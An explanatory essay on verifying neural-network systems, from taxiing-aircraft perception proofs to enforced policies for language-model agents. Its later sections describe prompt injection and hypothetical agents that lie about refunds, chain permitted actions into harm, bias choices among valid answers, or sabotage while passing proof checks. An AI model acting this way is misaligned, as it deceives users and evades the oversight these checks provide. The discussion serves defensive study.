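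The contract covers cases where the latest reading x and the previous reading y both lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The network's output must then be within 1.25 of y − 2x. To see why this is enough, write δ for the difference between the output and y − 2x, w for the next change in the wind, and e₁ and e₀ for the errors in the latest and previous readings. Most of the terms in the equations of motion cancel, and the car's next position is

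w − 2e₁ + e₀ + δ.

The four terms add up to at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3, and δ is always less than 1.25, so the car stays on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 of the middle, so the contract applies again at the next step.

The verifier Marabou proved that a network with more than 20,000 nodes meets this contract, and the proof assistant Agda checked the rest of the argument. Agda doesn't recheck Marabou's result, so the full proof depends on Marabou being correct. But in tests by Zhou and colleagues, the 2023 version of Marabou accepted false claims about other networks.

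Daggitt and colleagues admit that their network is far larger than the task requires. The formula y − 2x would meet the contract, which is also why the contract was easy to write. No such formula exists for camera images. A complete contract would have to give the correct distance for every possible image, and anyone who could write one would not need the network.

### A contract that somebody tested

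For most networks, a contract that the network never fails is probably false. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect learned model exists for any real-world application, because failures are too easy to find. A contract that failures are rare is more realistic, and testing can support it.

Suppose testers run the distance network on 100,000 images from ordinary driving, and no estimate is more than 5 metres too high. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the network breaks the contract on fewer than 3 images in 100,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the car makes ten decisions a second, it makes 10,000 in about 17 minutes. The chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the chances for each decision, so it is at most

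10,000 × 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.3.

After a long test with no failures and a correct proof, the engineers can conclude only that the chance of a broken contract in a 17-minute drive is at most 30%. If failures were independent, the limit would be 26%. The proof can't reduce the uncertainty left by the test.

| Tests without a failure | Limit per decision | Limit over 10,000 decisions | Limit over a million decisions |
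|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 30% | None |
| 3 million | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | None |
| 30 million | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The real risk of a crash may be much lower, since most overestimates on a clear road do no harm. But failures tend to come in runs. A low sun, for example, may cause bad estimates for fifty images in a row. For the same average failure rate, such runs mean that fewer drives have failures, but those drives are more dangerous, because a car can recover more easily from one bad estimate than from five seconds of them.

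Engineers can get tighter limits by measuring errors separately for different situations. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the size of perception errors often depends on the system's state, such as a vehicle's position. A single limit for all states must be loose enough for the worst one.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

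Several research groups have studied aircraft that use a camera to follow the centre line of a runway or taxiway. A network estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller steers accordingly.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) wanted a proof about a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. A verifier needs a precisely defined set of inputs, and nobody can define the set of all images that look like a runway. They therefore trained a second network, a generator, to produce the image a camera would record from a given position and heading. The generator also takes two numbers that account for differences between images from the same position, such as whether a painted dash is in view. The combined network takes four numbers as input instead of an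 image's 128 pixels.

They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to calculate the range of steering commands the networks could produce, then used the equations of motion to find all the cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft started on the runway within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it was certain to be near the centre line within 16 seconds and to stay there. It was also certain never to leave the runway, except when it started near an edge and pointed outwards, where the analysis was inconclusive for some starting points.

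This guarantee covers every image the generator can produce in the range Katz and colleagues checked. It assumes, without proof, that the camera produces only those images. The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and they left other weather and times of day for later work. They measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce, and the generator they chose came fairly close. But as adversarial examples show, a network can respond very differently to two similar images, so a proof about one doesn't apply to the other.

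Later work has improved both the proofs and the generators. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle, dividing its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With a greyscale generator, an earlier method (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*) had left more than a third of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 cells safe and found a start that led to a failure in each of the other 3,464, leaving none undecided.

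They also built a colour generator whose extra inputs stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of conditions instead of a range of numbers with no clear meaning. By publication, they had decided 82% of the cells for this version. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces, and all their images were simulated.

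A developer who picks a perception network that is easier to verify may get a less accurate one. In about ten hours on one graphics processor, the researchers could prove 120 cells safe with a small network of an easily verified type, but only 10 with a much larger network of another type. The small network's average error in judging distance was 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the larger one.

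### Replacing the camera with measured probabilities

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) took a different approach to an experimental Boeing taxiing system. They ran its network, TaxiNet, on 11,108 images with known positions and headings, and counted how often it made each kind of error. The table shows the results for heading.

| True heading | Images | Network gives "straight" | Network gives "left" | Network gives "right" |
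|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They then replaced the camera and the network with these percentages and a similar table for position. A program called a probabilistic model checker follows every possible sequence of estimates and commands and adds up the probabilities of those that end badly. The network's size doesn't affect this check, because the model contains only the tables.

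The first two decisions are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. It has a 27% chance of turning right when it should go straight on, mostly because the network misclassifies the aircraft's heading as "left". Once it points right, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes it past the 35-degree limit. So the chance of turning too far within two decisions is about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.

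The model checker guarantees that such a figure follows from the tables and the model of the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues say they assume that the images represent those the aircraft will meet and that conditions don't change. The model also treats each estimate as independent of the last, given the aircraft's position and heading, but glare on the lens could cause the same error many times in a row. The researchers calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but the software could handle only four steps within two hours.

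In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network got the heading right for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line during two periods of 20 steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that it started in the middle and pointing straight.

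| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
| Dark, then bright | 37% |
| Dark, then dark | 55% |
| Both kinds of image pooled | 31% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high in bright light and much too low in the dark. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the light changes at random from one step to the next, which does not happen when an aircraft taxis.

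In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build a model from data in one environment and use it to calculate a lower limit on the chance that the system stays safe. They then check the model's assumptions by using data from a new environment to estimate the probability that the model still applies there. The result has two parts, for example "there is a 90% chance that the model fits this airport, and if it does, the aircraft stays safe at least 97% of the time". Poor lighting at an airport would lower the first number, and the operator would then know not to rely on the second.

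### Working out the contract from the rest of the system

In their study of assumption generation, Păsăreanu and colleagues had a program calculate the weakest contract that would keep the aircraft safe. The program used only the controller and a simplified model of the aircraft's motion, not measurements of what TaxiNet does. "Weakest" means that every network that keeps the aircraft safe meets the contract.

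The contract allows many errors. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing right. The network may wrongly place it near the line, or wrongly give its heading as straight, but it mustn't do both, because the controller would then steer straight ahead and the aircraft could leave the taxiway. The contract is a more useful target for testers than overall accuracy because it separates harmless errors from dangerous ones.

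Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the contract. They propose a monitor that stops the system as soon as the network's estimates violate a stricter version of the contract. The monitor has access only to the estimates, not the aircraft's true position. This is enough in the model, where the starting position and the commands since then determine where the aircraft is. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or a worn tyre could also change the aircraft's position.

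In the model, the monitor keeps the aircraft on the taxiway whatever the network does. But it does this by stopping the aircraft, and the chance that it has done so approaches 100% as the journey gets longer. That chance rises more slowly with a more accurate network.

### Language-model agents and enforced policies

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send emails, edit files or make payments. Software between the model and the tools can block any action that breaks a policy. One reason to have such software is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them.

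A program enforces a policy by checking each action before it happens. Proving something about the policy is a separate step, which many of these systems omit.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), gets its guarantee from the way it divides the work:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the tools.
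2. Another model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text, such as an address from an email.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of information came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the policy.

An instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the email. It could still change information the program uses, for example by supplying the attacker's address, and the policy then has to block it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The guarantee assumes that the interpreter works correctly and that the policies forbid the right things.

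AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for writing rules such as "before deleting a file, ask the user". It prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by agents that write code, and all hazardous actions in a set of household robot tasks. These are test results, and they depend on how well the rule writers anticipated the dangers. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robot tasks, they caught only 71% of the hazards.

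VeriGuard, a 2025 system from researchers at Google, adds a proof. A language model writes the policy as a program, along with formal conditions the program must satisfy, and a verifier checks that it does. The program then checks the agent's actions during use. The proof shows that the program meets its conditions, but not that the conditions express what the user wanted.

### What a policy can't see

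Suppose a company's policy allows its agent to email existing customers, but not to attach confidential files. The agent tells a customer by email that a refund was paid yesterday, when it wasn't. The email goes out because the recipient is an existing customer and nothing is attached. Even a perfect proof that the system enforces the policy wouldn't prevent this, because the policy doesn't cover whether the email is true.

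The company could fix this problem by requiring the software to look up every refund in the payment records before an email mentions it, because the records are a separate source for the fact. That doesn't work for a claim like "our engineers think the fault is harmless", where the agent's summary of a long discussion may be the only source. CaMeL has the same limit. It doesn't stop hidden text from making a model summarise an email wrongly if the summary goes only to the user who asked for it, because no information has gone anywhere it shouldn't.

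A series of permitted actions can also do harm. Suppose an agent running a warehouse is allowed to change the guards' shifts and open the loading gate for deliveries. If it sends the night guard home and then books a delivery for 3 a.m., the gate will open with no guard there. A policy applied to one action at a time allows both.

A policy with a memory could forbid opening the gate when no guard is on duty. The main obstacle is that somebody first has to state which outcomes are bad, and nobody will have thought of them all. The number of possible sequences is a smaller problem. An agent with 50 permitted actions has about 312 million five-action sequences, and a model checker can often handle that many.

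*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about tests. Agents often fail because of how their planning, memory, tools and users interact, so evidence about each part doesn't add up to evidence about the whole. Of the 262 papers reviewed, 105 were mainly about how agents behave, and only 14 were mainly about whether results stay valid over time.

Contracts are one way to connect the parts. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) gives a theorem, checked in Lean, about hierarchies of components, including supervised teams of AI agents. If every component meets its own obligations, and each supervising component correctly checks those directly below it, the whole system meets its top-level specification. Gopinath notes that this guarantee covers only what the specification states, and that somebody still has to prove that the real software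 matches the model. For example, if the specification requires approval for every payment, the theorem can guarantee that each payment was approved, but not that the approver was told the truth about it.

### Answers that come with a proof

Some of the core's outputs can be checked without trusting the core. Suppose a model answers that 8,051 isn't a prime number because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can multiply the two numbers and confirm that the answer is right, even if the model is careless or trying to deceive.

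The same method works for much harder questions if the model supplies a formal proof and a small program checks it. The guarantee is:

for every model m, if the checker accepts m's proof that an answer y meets S, then y meets S.

This theorem holds for every core, as do the theorems about wrappers that can override the core. The checker can ignore where the proof came from because the proof contains everything needed to judge the answer. An email about a refund does not contain the evidence a checker would need to judge it.

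A model can therefore be useful even if it often fails, as Kleppmann argued. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) reports a benchmark in which language models had to write programs with proofs for 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded for 27% of the specifications in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, two other languages for verified programs. Current models would probably do better, but even at 27%, the programs that pass are as trustworthy as those from a model that always succeeds.

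The checker and the specification remain in the trusted base, and the checker has to be more robust than it would if an honest author wrote the proofs. Training that rewards a model for accepted proofs also rewards any trick that gets a false proof accepted. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean used such a trick, though people wrote it to demonstrate the problem.

The answer also has to be in a form the checker can read. The same newsletter describes a method called Safe, which translates each step of a model's mathematical reasoning from ordinary language into Lean and looks for a proof. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof may prove a different claim, so the user must trust the translation or read the Lean statement.

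Checking a model's proof does not show that the model's other outputs are correct. Suppose a model writes a function that computes square roots, with a proof that the result is accurate for every positive number up to a million. In a covering note, it adds that the function also works for larger numbers. The proof checker processes the function and the proof but not the note, which may be false.

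A model can also influence the result by choosing among correct answers. If a hospital asks for a nurses' rota that meets a list of rules, thousands of rotas may qualify. The model could always pick one that gives the same nurse the worst shifts, and the checker would accept it each time. The hospital can add a fairness rule, but the model still chooses among the rotas that qualify.

An accepted proof is equally weak evidence about the model's aims. A model that would sabotage its users' work given the chance can submit the same program and proof as one that would not. If both are equally likely to do so, the likelihood ratio is 1, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the model had harmful aims should still think so after the checker has accepted a thousand of its proofs.
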